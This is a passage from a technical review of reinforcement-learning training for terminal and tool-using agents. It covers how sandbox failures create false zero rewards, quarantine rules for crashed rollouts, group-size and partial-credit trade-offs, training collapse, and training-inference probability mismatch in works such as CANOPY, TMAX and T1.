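| Yan and colleagues, fourth campaign | Attempts to start a sandbox that failed | 30.5% |

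The KwaiKAT team's rate is high but comparable to the others. But the table doesn't show how many wrong scores reached the trainer. Du and colleagues removed the failed rollouts they counted, and the Amazon trainer retried the failures it detected. In KAT-Coder's case, about 6–7% of samples received wrong verdicts that looked the same as correct ones.

The causes are also similar. In Amazon's cluster, creating a sandbox for one set of tasks took a median of 17.4 seconds if the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. In a check of 280 tasks, nine received no verdict because the 120-second limit for starting a sandbox included the download. NVIDIA had a related problem while training the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Unpacking a container took two to three minutes and led to cascading failures until engineers prepared the containers in advance. Sandboxes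 and tool calls caused 36% of the software failures in that project's reinforcement learning, and the engine that generates the model's text caused 56%. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how many rollouts failed.

Environment variables also caused trouble at Amazon. The cluster software added an estimated 23,400 of them to each new container, one set for every network service in the same part of the cluster. Commands ran faster in a test after the team switched this off, but the team doesn't report that the extra variables caused any wrong verdicts.

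In a much smaller run, cancelled trials entered the training data as failures. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had AI agents build and train other agents. One agent set up its rollout software under two identities, which caused the system's health checks to cancel 224 of 455 trials. Of the 72 rollouts it trained on, 26 were cancelled trials with a reward of zero. The trained model solved 9 repository-repair tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The zero rewards may have contributed to the drop, but the agent had also made other mistakes, including omitting all command output from the training text.

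### Drops that look alike

Du and colleagues describe two runs in which reward fell sharply for different reasons. In the first, validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 rollouts reached the verifier, and the team traced the rest to failures in task set-up. If the missing rollouts counted as zeros and the policy was as good as before, the expected reward would be 0.556 × 60/172, or about 0.19, so the set-up failures explain most of the drop.

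Smaller distortions can affect comparisons between runs. In another experiment, the team tested the same initial model four times, once for each of four training runs, and the scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When the team left out tasks that had failed for technical reasons, the largest difference shrank to 0.8 points.

Sandbox errors did not cause the collapse in the second run. Training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps, and validation reward fell with it, but at most 1.6% of rollouts had set-up failures in the second half of the run, when the policy stopped using its tools. The average number of turns dropped from about 19 to 1 because the agent wrote its shell commands as ordinary text instead of making valid tool calls. The probabilities computed by the generation engine and the trainer also drifted apart, but the team could not tell whether this helped cause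 the collapse or resulted from it. The drift was still a usable warning, because the correlation between the two sets of probabilities fell below 0.95 eight steps before the team stopped the run.

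## CANOPY on AppWorld: server faults scored as the agent's failures

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rough figure in *Explore More, Drift Less* for how much a more reliable environment may help training. Before they stabilised the server that ran their agents' code, training runs levelled off with the agent solving about 47% of test tasks. Comparable runs on the stabilised server reached 73–74%.

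AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, such as Gmail and Spotify, with about 100 fictitious users. The agent writes Python, runs it in an interpreter, reads the output and continues, often for dozens of turns. According to *ProST* (2025), an average task takes about 50 lines of code. These tasks have a lot in common with terminal tasks, even though the agent uses an interpreter instead of a shell. The agent's changes persist, it can run almost any code, and unit tests inspect only the final state of the simulated data. Pu and colleagues give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

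The CANOPY training method raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 22.8% to 79.5% on 168 held-out tasks, using 90 training tasks and 32 rollouts of each task per step.

The gap of about 26 points between the old and new servers is larger than the effect of any algorithm change the team tested. But the team describes the runs only as similar, and it can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer false zeros and how much from fewer lost rollouts. The team attributes the plateau to silent corruption of the environment. For example, if one agent's changes leak into another agent's simulated mailbox, correct code can leave the wrong final state and fail the tests.

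Wu, Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026). They made tools fail at random while they trained a 3-billion-parameter travel-planning agent, then tested it with reliable tools. Failure rates up to 5% made little difference, but at 10% training slowed and the final success rate dropped noticeably. Their agent received an error message each time a tool failed, unlike an agent whose environment is silently corrupted.

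### Who caused the failure?

Since the agent's own code can also crash the environment, CANOPY assigns failures by cause.

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent's code loops forever or floods an application with requests until time runs out | Score 0 |
| The agent's code exhausts the rollout's own memory allowance | Score 0 |
| The agent's requests corrupt data in its own rollout only | Score 0 |
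| A different rollout exhausts the memory of a shared worker process, and the system kills the worker | Quarantine |
| A worker process crashes or stops responding | Quarantine |
| Corrupted data spreads from one rollout to another | Quarantine |
| A request fails because of the infrastructure | Quarantine |

The rule assigns fault to individual rollouts rather than to the policy as a whole. A rollout should not get a zero because code from a neighbouring rollout exhausted the shared memory, even though the same policy produced both.

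*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a similar rule for a model that designs chips and writes code for graphics processors. An AI agent, which ran much of the project, kept a closed list of infrastructure errors and retried any rollout that hit one. Every other failure counted against the model, and training stopped if too many rollouts still had no verdict.

### One lost success among eight rollouts

The earlier group of eight rollouts had two real successes. If a server crash destroys one of them before the tests run, the trainer can handle the crash in several ways.

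| Treatment of the crashed rollout | Its advantage | Surviving success | Each of the six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, for comparison | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Score it 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Score it 0, compute advantages, then drop it from the update | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Quarantine it before computing advantages | none | +2.45 | −0.41 |

Quarantine keeps the false zero out of training, and the crashed rollout contributes nothing to the update.

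Whether the trainer drops the crash before or after computing advantages makes little difference in the last two rows, but it matters much more when the other seven rollouts all succeed. If the trainer scores the crash as 0 and drops it afterwards, the false zero still lowers the group's mean, and each of the seven successes gets an advantage of +0.38. The trainer then reinforces everything those agents did, including any useless steps, although the group contains no real difference to learn from. If the trainer quarantines the crash first, the seven rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. CANOPY and *ClawGym II* both remove crashed rollouts from the advantage calculation as well as the update.

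Wu and colleagues deliberately use the opposite order for rollouts that exceed the length limit. They include these rollouts when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, then leave them out of the update. This is consistent with quarantine, because an agent that reached the limit did fail to finish, so its score is not a false zero.

Substituting another score for the missing one causes other problems. *iCoder-27B* marks a missing verdict with −1. If the trainer treated that marker as an ordinary reward, the lost success in the example would get an advantage of −2.00, much worse than with a zero. Using the mean of the other scores keeps the mean correct but shrinks the standard deviation, which would raise the surviving success's advantage from +2.45 to +2.62. *iCoder-27B* avoids both problems by excluding the rollout from the group's statistics.

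*CUA-SWE* (2026), which concerns agents that repair software with a visual interface, applies a stricter rule, using a group only if every rollout in it has a valid score. This keeps all groups the same size, but it discards a larger share of groups when the groups are large. If each rollout independently has a 1% chance of lacking a valid score, the rule discards 8% of groups of eight and 28% of groups of 32.

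Large groups also make an undetected fault more damaging. If all 32 rollouts of a task succeed but a crash causes one to be scored as a failure, that rollout gets an advantage of −5.57, compared with −2.65 in a group of eight. CANOPY's training reward eventually passed 0.99, so most groups late in training were all successes and vulnerable to this error.

Quarantine can't recover the work lost in the crash. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that can resume an interrupted rollout. It saves the sandbox's files and running processes together with the agent's history, and resumes only from a save that contains all three. Otherwise an agent could resume with a history that mentions files missing from the restored sandbox.

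### When the rule blames the wrong side

Pu and colleagues describe their method of attributing failures to the server or the agent as a heuristic, and they know of no exact method for agents that run arbitrary code. If a crash that the agent caused is attributed to the server, the failure disappears from training. A risky approach that succeeds half the time and crashes the worker half the time would then appear to succeed every time. A server fault attributed to the agent produces a false zero.

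Memory limits can make it hard to separate server faults from the agent's failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of a fixed Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. When the cluster killed any container that exceeded its task's recommended memory, even briefly, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. If training resembles these tests, quarantine mostly removes rollouts that would have scored zero anyway, which makes the success rate of the remaining group somewhat too high.

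Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that would not have worked before. In one task, some models first installed a large set of Python packages and, under tight limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Scoring the out-of-memory runs as zero would train the policy to use less memory, whereas quarantining them would remove that training signal. Which is better depends on whether the limit is a deliberate part of the task. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers chose time and memory limits generous enough not to affect the scores.

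Timeouts are just as ambiguous. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge whether code is correct, gives zero to a rollout that uses up its token budget but excludes one that exceeds its time limit. The distinction makes sense because a slow machine can delay the agent's commands but can't change how many tokens the agent writes. However, it also excludes rollouts that time out because the agent wrote an infinite loop, whereas CANOPY would penalise them.

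A verifier can also grade whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed Terminal-Bench attempts and found that 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. An automatic zero would have marked those attempts as failures. The weakest agents timed out more often than they submitted wrong answers, so excluding every timeout could remove much of the data from a weak policy early in training.

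The largest gap in the CANOPY evidence is that the team did not log how many rollouts it quarantined. The KwaiKAT team's audit found sandbox failures in about 16% of rollouts, but the CANOPY figure could be far lower, and nobody can check whether the excluded rollouts came mostly from hard tasks. Pu and colleagues would have liked to retrain with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure, which would put an upper bound on the effect of removing them. Their logs show that no rollout aborted while the model was generating text, but text generation is a different part of the system.

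The team also used harsher scoring in a second experiment, where a 9-billion-parameter model repaired code repositories through a shell. A wrong patch scored 0, but a crash, a timeout or a missing patch scored −0.2. The team doesn't report whether it first removed crashes caused by the server. If it didn't, even this small penalty could have a large effect, because GRPO divides each rollout's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven wrong patches and one crash, the crashed rollout would get an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the other seven had all succeeded. The model still improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks, so any such errors did not prevent learning.

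### Why hard tasks can look harmful

Even with perfect scoring, only mixed groups contribute to training. Pu and colleagues call the probability of a mixed group the task's signal coverage. If each of *n* rollouts succeeds independently with probability *p*, it is

$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that all rollouts succeed and that all of them fail. For a task the policy solves 5% of the time, coverage is 34% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 32.

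| True success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

Small groups also give erratic updates on hard tasks. A lone success among *n* rollouts gets an advantage of √(*n* − 1), and each failure gets −1/√(*n* − 1), so one lucky rollout gets *n* − 1 times the weight of any single failure. At a 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain just one success. In groups of 32, the share falls to 40%.

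A team that trains with small groups could therefore see hard tasks use up sandbox time, contribute nothing in most steps and occasionally push the policy towards whatever one lucky agent did. Pu and colleagues argue that these tasks only need more rollouts, but a team whose scores improve after removing them may conclude that they were harmful. In the paper's main run, groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easier ones had stopped. Removing the hardest tasks lowered the test score by 6.0 points.

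This supports keeping hard tasks when groups are large, but a lack of mixed groups can't fully explain why others found those tasks harmful. LOOP, an earlier method that dropped AppWorld's hardest tasks, rewarded the fraction of tests passed, so rewards within a group could differ even when no rollout solved the task. The team never removed the hard tasks from a run with groups of eight, which would have tested its argument directly.

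To choose a group size, the team estimates the success rate *p* on the hardest tasks with a trial run and picks a target coverage *τ*. The number of rollouts should then be at least about

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 80% coverage at a 5% success rate, this gives 32 rollouts, the same group size Ivison and colleagues use in *TMAX*. At a 1% success rate it gives about 160, and if the policy never succeeds, no number of rollouts is enough. The main AppWorld run already needed 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU hours.

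### More rollouts or partial credit?

Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, is a cheaper way to get differences within a group.

Wu and colleagues argue for it. They trained travel-planning agents of three sizes with groups of eight and compared an all-or-nothing reward with several alternatives. One gave partial credit throughout training, and another started with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing.

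| Model size | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Partial credit, then all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The all-or-nothing reward never gave the best result, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient for long tasks. That conclusion seems too strong, because the all-or-nothing reward was within two points of the best reward for the smallest and largest models. Reinforcement learning with partial credit also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of unrelated questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, compared with 38.7% for the all-or-nothing version.

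Pu and colleagues object that partial credit can reward an approach that will never solve the task. For example, an agent that does nothing will pass a test that checks whether it left unrelated data alone. When they switched CANOPY's reward to the fraction of tests passed, its score fell from 79.5% to 77.7%. They treat this result as suggestive and conclude only that partial credit is unnecessary when groups are large.

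The two studies are compatible, because partial credit may help when groups are small and make little difference when they are large. But neither study varied both the reward and the group size. Until someone does, the choice between partial credit and more rollouts probably depends on how much a rollout costs. More rollouts are safer if sandboxes are cheap and the policy sometimes succeeds, while partial credit is more attractive if successes are extremely rare and the individual tests measure real progress.

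### Seven runs with high training reward

To test each part of CANOPY, the team changed one setting at a time and retrained the model for 90 steps. The table shows the state of each training run at the last step and its score on the held-out tasks, averaged over four test runs. The gradient norm measures the size of the change the trainer computes for the weights.

| Version | Entropy | Gradient norm | Training reward | Test score |
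|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.217 | 0.014 | 0.997 | 79.5% |
| Partial-credit reward | 0.194 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged per rollout instead of per token | 0.140 | 0.019 | 0.994 | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.993 | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 47,000 | 0.984 | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 0.156 | 0.045 | 0.931 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.946 | 62.1% |

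All seven versions earned a training reward above 0.93, but their test scores ranged from 62% to 80%. Someone who watched only the training reward would have called every run successful. The two lowest rewards did belong to the two worst models, but differences of about 0.01 in training reward corresponded to several points in test score, and few people would act on a difference that small.

Entropy is useful mainly as a sign that the policy is narrowing. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Runs with and without the penalty looked almost the same until about step 70, when entropy in the run without it collapsed. That run's score on a separate development set stalled at 81.6%, while the full method kept improving to 87.3%. This failure also showed up in the gradient norm, but the norm stayed below 0.07 in every other version, including the two worst.

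Pu and colleagues note that ranking the runs by entropy gives almost the same order as ranking them by test score. The run with groups of eight is a large exception, with the third-highest entropy and the second-lowest test score. The run with no KL penalty and the run with two updates per batch had nearly identical entropy, but their test scores were ten points apart. Across these seven runs, training reward had a higher rank correlation with test score (0.93) than entropy did (0.79).

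The team acknowledges that the causes of the two largest losses are uncertain. With groups of eight, the model trained on only a quarter as many rollouts over the same number of steps, so the 16.4-point loss combines the effects of poorer coverage and less data. Making two updates per batch was meant to test the effect of learning from slightly outdated rollouts, but it also doubled the number of updates and halved the rollouts used for each. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 17.4-point loss.

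The team trained each version only once. It estimates the error from the four test runs at about half a percentage point, but that excludes the variation between training runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that even a fixed model's single-run score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The 16- and 17-point losses are probably real, but the 1.8-point difference for partial credit may be noise.

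Training can also be failing when entropy looks healthy. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write varied reasoning for each task but use much the same set of templates for every task. Entropy stays high because it measures variety within one task, not whether the reasoning depends on the task. To detect the problem, the paper computes the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning under each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is specific to its task, the probability should be highest under the original prompt. With 64 prompts, purely templated reasoning would match its original prompt only 1.56% of the time, by chance. In the paper's experiments, which included code execution, a measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

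Wang and colleagues partly blame the same KL penalty that helped CANOPY. When the rewards in a group barely differ, the task provides little signal, but the penalty still affects the policy in the same way for every prompt. They therefore update only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. CANOPY used a very weak penalty, which may be why the penalty helped. However, Pu and colleagues did not measure whether their agent's reasoning depended on the task.

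## Tmax and T1: collapse during training on long terminal tasks

In *TMAX*, Ivison and colleagues often saw training on terminal tasks improve for about 300 steps and then collapse. Better sandboxes, a different learning rule, larger groups and more precise arithmetic all helped. In *T1*, Yang and colleagues trained a much larger model on similar tasks and report no collapse in reward, although some of their runs stalled. Both teams also had to handle training-inference mismatch, in which the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains the model on them compute different probabilities for the same token.

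### Two training set-ups

| | Ivison and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 billion parameters in the main run | 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token |
| Training tasks | 13,565 synthetic tasks | 15,000 synthetic tasks |
| Reward | Pass or fail | Number of checks passed, divided by 20 |
| Algorithm | DPPO, a variant of GRPO | PPO with a critic |
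| Rollouts per step | 32 on each of 8 tasks | 1 on each of 512 tasks |
| Typical rollout in training | 25–30 turns | 10 turns at first, about 21 later |
| Age of the rollouts | Up to 4 steps | 1 step |
| Length of the run | 500 steps | About 110 steps |
| Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% → 29.6% | 49.4% → 64.0% |

The TMAX recipe helped small models most. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 15.5% to 24.6%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's only from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is within the noise. T1 made almost half of its gain in the first 10 training steps.

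T1 did not collapse, but its run may have ended before a similar problem could appear. It used about 56,000 rollouts in 110 steps, while the TMAX runs that collapsed after 300 steps had already trained on about 77,000.

### How good is the evidence for the TMAX remedies?

Ivison and colleagues credit four choices with making training more stable.

| Choice | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
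| DPPO instead of GRPO | More stable in early pilot runs | One sentence, with no curve or figures |
| 32 rollouts per task instead of 8 | Less collapse | Curves of average training reward |
| Output layer in 32-bit precision | Smaller and rarer spikes in the mismatch | Curves for the first 100 steps |
| More reliable sandboxes | Some runs trained smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300 | A statement, with no curve |

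Only the group-size experiment has published reward curves. Both runs used 256 rollouts per step, so the run with groups of eight covered 32 tasks per step and the run with groups of 32 covered eight tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of more rollouts per task from the effect of fewer tasks per step. Both runs also used an earlier harness and sandbox system, and the team doesn't say whether groups of eight still collapsed after it improved the sandboxes.

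GRPO can give a lone success a very large advantage, but that can't explain the difference here because this team only subtracts the group mean. A lone success gets +0.88 in a group of eight and +0.97 in a group of 32. Noise in the mean may matter more. If the policy solves a task half the time, the mean of eight rewards has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for 32 rewards.

The sandbox result is the most striking, and it fits the KwaiKAT team's report that collapses became about a tenth as frequent after it repaired its sandboxes. But neither team reports matched runs with and without the sandbox errors. Random errors mostly add noise, so sandbox errors would probably cause a collapse only if they depended on the policy's behaviour, for example if installations timed out more often than other commands.

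The published test scores don't show how stable each run was. The team evaluated its runs every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, partly to be fair to datasets such as CLI-Gym, whose runs collapsed later. That makes sense for comparing datasets, but a run that collapsed at step 400 can still have a good score in the paper.

### Stalls in T1

T1's first campaign used a pass-or-fail reward on the TMAX tasks. The model improved from 43.8% to 47.2% by step 30 but never reached the 49.4% that supervised training had achieved.

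One visible problem was PPO's critic. Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of its reward predictions with explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual return} - \text{predicted return})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual return})}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that always makes the same prediction. The untrained critic started at −33.6, so the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. Subtracting its predictions therefore added noise to the advantages. For the main run, the team trained the critic in advance, and explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

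In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate for the critic improved its explained variance from −39 to +0.11, but reward stayed flat. The team then turned to the tasks and the reward. The main run differed from the first campaign in its reward, tasks, starting weights and use of routing replay (explained below), so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

In the 27-billion-parameter trials, the number of turns also grew out of control, because the reward counted passed checks and the policy could get more reward by working longer. A length penalty did not help, and the average exceeded 50 turns. In the main run, which had no length penalty, the number of turns doubled and then levelled off after step 60.

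The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* also uses PPO instead of GRPO, because some harnesses split a long session into several training samples with different histories when they summarise the conversation or hand part of the work to another agent. It is then unclear which samples GRPO should compare.

### How two engines produce a biased update

An inference engine generates the rollouts, handling many requests together and reusing earlier calculations to save time. A separate trainer then runs the same tokens through the same weights to compute the update. Each program has its own kernels, the routines that run operations on a graphics processor, and these may add numbers in different orders.

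The order of addition matters because computers round each sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 256 if the machine adds from left to right. The format can't represent 257, so each sum rounds back to 256. If the machine adds 1 + 1 first, the answer is 258. Kernels usually keep running sums at higher precision, which makes the errors smaller, but they still pass through dozens of layers.

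The output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent scores only in steps of 0.125. If the two programs round the same score to neighbouring values, the token's odds differ by about 13% (a factor of e^0.125).

A simplified example shows how such differences bias an update. An agent chooses one of three commands, and the two programs compute different probabilities for two of them. The differences are larger than usual to keep the numbers readable.

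| Command | Success rate | Probability in the inference engine | Probability in the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 32% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 38% | 34% |

Rollouts from the inference engine succeed 47% of the time. Command B succeeds 50% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.03 and the trainer makes it more likely. Under the trainer's own probabilities, however, the average success rate is 51%, so Command B should have an advantage of −0.01 and become less likely. More rollouts won't correct this, because the inference engine samples them all using its own probabilities.

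The importance ratio can correct for the difference between the trainer's probabilities and the inference engine's. If the trainer multiplies each command's update by its own probability for that command divided by the inference engine's, command A gets a weight of 1.125, B gets 1 and C gets 0.89. On average, this gives the same update as sampling from the trainer's own probabilities.

### Small errors over 20,000 tokens

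The exact correction for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Suppose the error in each token's log-probability is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is a difference of about 1% in the probability. Over 20,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 1.41, \qquad e^{1.41} \approx 4.1$$

The weight of a typical rollout is therefore too high or too low by a factor of about 4. If the total errors follow a normal distribution, a batch of 512 rollouts with these uneven weights gives only as much information as about 69 equally weighted ones. Errors that all have the same sign add up even faster. A consistent error of 0.0001 per token would change the weight by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

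PPO and GRPO avoid this product by giving each token its own ratio, which in this example usually stays within a few percent of 1. This makes the updates much less erratic, but it corrects only for the choice of the current token. It doesn't correct for the fact that a slightly different policy issued all the earlier commands and so produced the current state of the sandbox. Yang and colleagues credit this point to Liu and colleagues' *When Speed Kills Stability* (2025), which traces collapses in reinforcement learning to training-inference mismatch.

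### Higher precision in the output layer

Ivison and colleagues reduced the rounding error by keeping the output layer in 32-bit precision. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, this greatly reduced the largest log-probability difference between the two programs. An older Qwen 3 model of similar size had no large spikes even without the change. A team that switches to a newer model can therefore get this mismatch without changing its training code.

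The experiment shows that the change reduces mismatch, but not that it prevents collapse. The curves cover only the first 100 steps, while the collapses usually came after step 300, and the paper doesn't compare rewards with and without the change. The *Arctic-SWE* team, whose pipeline the next section covers, also had to make numerical and cache fixes.

The main drawback is memory use. T1's vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so 32-bit scores take about 1 megabyte per position in a rollout. For a rollout of 84,000 tokens, the scores alone take about 83 gigabytes before the software divides them among several processors.

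### Stale rollouts

Rollouts can also differ from the current policy because the weights have changed since the inference engine generated them. In asynchronous training, the engine works on the next batch while the trainer is still learning from the last one. Yang and colleagues separate the two kinds of difference:

$$\underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{t} - \log \pi^{\text{engine}}_{t-1}}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{t} - \log \pi^{\text{train}}_{t-1}}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{t-1} - \log \pi^{\text{engine}}_{t-1}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

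Here *t* counts updates, and each π is the probability of the same token. The learning term should not be zero, because updates are meant to change the policy. The mismatch term compares the probabilities that two programs compute from the same weights, so any difference is an error.

T1 uses the trainer to compute both probabilities in the importance ratio. This removes the mismatch from the ratio, but the mismatch still affects the data because the inference engine chose the tokens. In the three-command example, every ratio would be exactly 1 before the update, and the trainer would still make command B more likely. This method makes it especially important to reduce the mismatch at its source.

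Very stale rollouts can make training collapse. Yang and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, in which GRPO collapsed when the rollouts were eight updates old but some combinations of other methods did not. Nobody has shown how stale rollouts can safely be on terminal tasks. TMAX allows four steps, half the age at which GRPO collapsed in mathematics.

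Asynchronous training reduces the time expensive hardware sits idle waiting for fresh rollouts, but it is hard to judge how much time this saves in T1. T1 reports 16 minutes for generation and 41 for training, and describes the two as overlapping. A step should then take 41 minutes, but the reported time is 57, the sum of the two.

### When the same text becomes different tokens

Many harnesses save the conversation as text and convert all of it back into tokens before each turn. The new tokens can differ from the ones the policy generated, a problem called retokenization drift. For example, a policy might write "summary" as two tokens, "sum" and "mary", although the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, would normally use one. If the trainer learns from the converted version, it computes the probability of a token that the policy never generated, and it computes the probability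 of every later token from a slightly different history.

The text itself can change too. Yang and colleagues found that a chat template can delete the model's earlier reasoning and that a harness can change the spacing in a tool call.

Short tests rarely reveal this kind of drift, such as the token mismatch that affected about 40% of the KwaiKAT team's samples at around 200 turns. If every turn carries the same independent risk, that rate implies that drift starts about once in 390 turns, and a 10-turn test has a 2.5% chance of containing it.

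The fix is to pass tokens between the programs instead of text. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes bypassing the inference engine's chat interface, which applies the template and tokenizes the conversation again, and sending requests straight to the part that generates tokens. This takes extra engineering because most harnesses are built to exchange text messages.

T1 keeps the original tokens for training even when the harness has converted the history. In a check of 1,402 samples, none of the tokens the trainer learned from had changed. The history still differed for 2.6% of tokens in the run that the team checked, because the policy had received the converted version while the trainer used the original. To remove this difference, the harness would have to store its history as tokens.

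### When the model uses different experts

T1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 expert layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can swap them. The trainer then updates an expert that played no part in choosing the token. Even if only one in every 10,000 router selections differs, a rollout with 10,000 generated tokens contains about 48 differences.

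Routing replay prevents these swaps. The inference engine records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones. The router can still learn, because the trainer recalculates how much weight to give each selected expert. Yang and colleagues took the method from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), by Ma and colleagues.

The record takes up 1,536 bytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a rollout of 33,000 tokens, and adds less than 3% overhead to rollout generation. With replay on, the team switched off load balancing, which encourages the router to spread work across experts, because it conflicts with the recorded selections. The team also dropped the KL penalty, because the reference model selects its own experts and would differ from the policy even with identical weights.

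Token passing and routing replay together reduced the average absolute gap in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013. The team did not test them separately. The measured gap also includes changes from learning, so the mismatch itself may have fallen by more than the measured gap did.

The remaining gap is still substantial over a long rollout. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an average gap of 0.021 would compound over 10,000 generated tokens into a typical factor of about 14 for the whole rollout, and a gap of 0.013 into a factor of about 5. The paper doesn't compare rewards with and without the two methods, so their effect on stability is unknown.

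### GRPO's clipping and DPPO's limit

The remedies so far reduce the disagreement between the two programs. Clipping limits the damage from the disagreement that remains, including the effect of stale rollouts. In GRPO, a token stops contributing to the update when its importance ratio is outside a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2, and the update would push the ratio further out.

DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation) limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives its rule as

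$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t\,(r_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by *M*, so *M* = 0 removes the token from the update. *Â* is the advantage, *r* is the importance ratio, *D* measures how far the policy has moved and *δ* is the limit on *D*. In the version that Ivison and colleagues used, *D* is the absolute change in the probability of the chosen token, and *δ* is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The table compares this limit with a GRPO range of 0.8 to 1.2.

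| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Further change in the same direction under GRPO | Under DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 2.00 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 30% → 38% | 1.27 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 99% → 81% | 0.82 | Allowed | Blocked |

GRPO's rule restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Rare tokens are often part of trying something new, such as an unfamiliar command, so blocking them can slow exploration. They are also sensitive to mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.10% and the trainer computes 0.13%, the ratio is 1.3 before any learning has happened, and GRPO would ignore the token if it had a positive advantage.

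DPPO does not cap the ratio used to weight each token, so a token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% stays well within the limit but gets a weight of 10. The simplified measure also covers only the chosen token, so it doesn't detect changes among the alternatives. Comparing the entire vocabulary at every position would take a lot of computation.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPPO and reports that it trained more efficiently and stably than GRPO, even without routing replay. The argument for DPPO is persuasive, but the evidence from terminal tasks is limited to the TMAX pilot runs. T1 used ordinary PPO clipping with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and did not collapse in its 110 steps, so DPPO is not essential for a run of that length.

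### The earlier explanation: a policy that repeats itself

Before these terminal studies, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described collapse as a policy increasingly repeating itself. The researchers trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site, with at most five turns per rollout. In two of the games, Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed.

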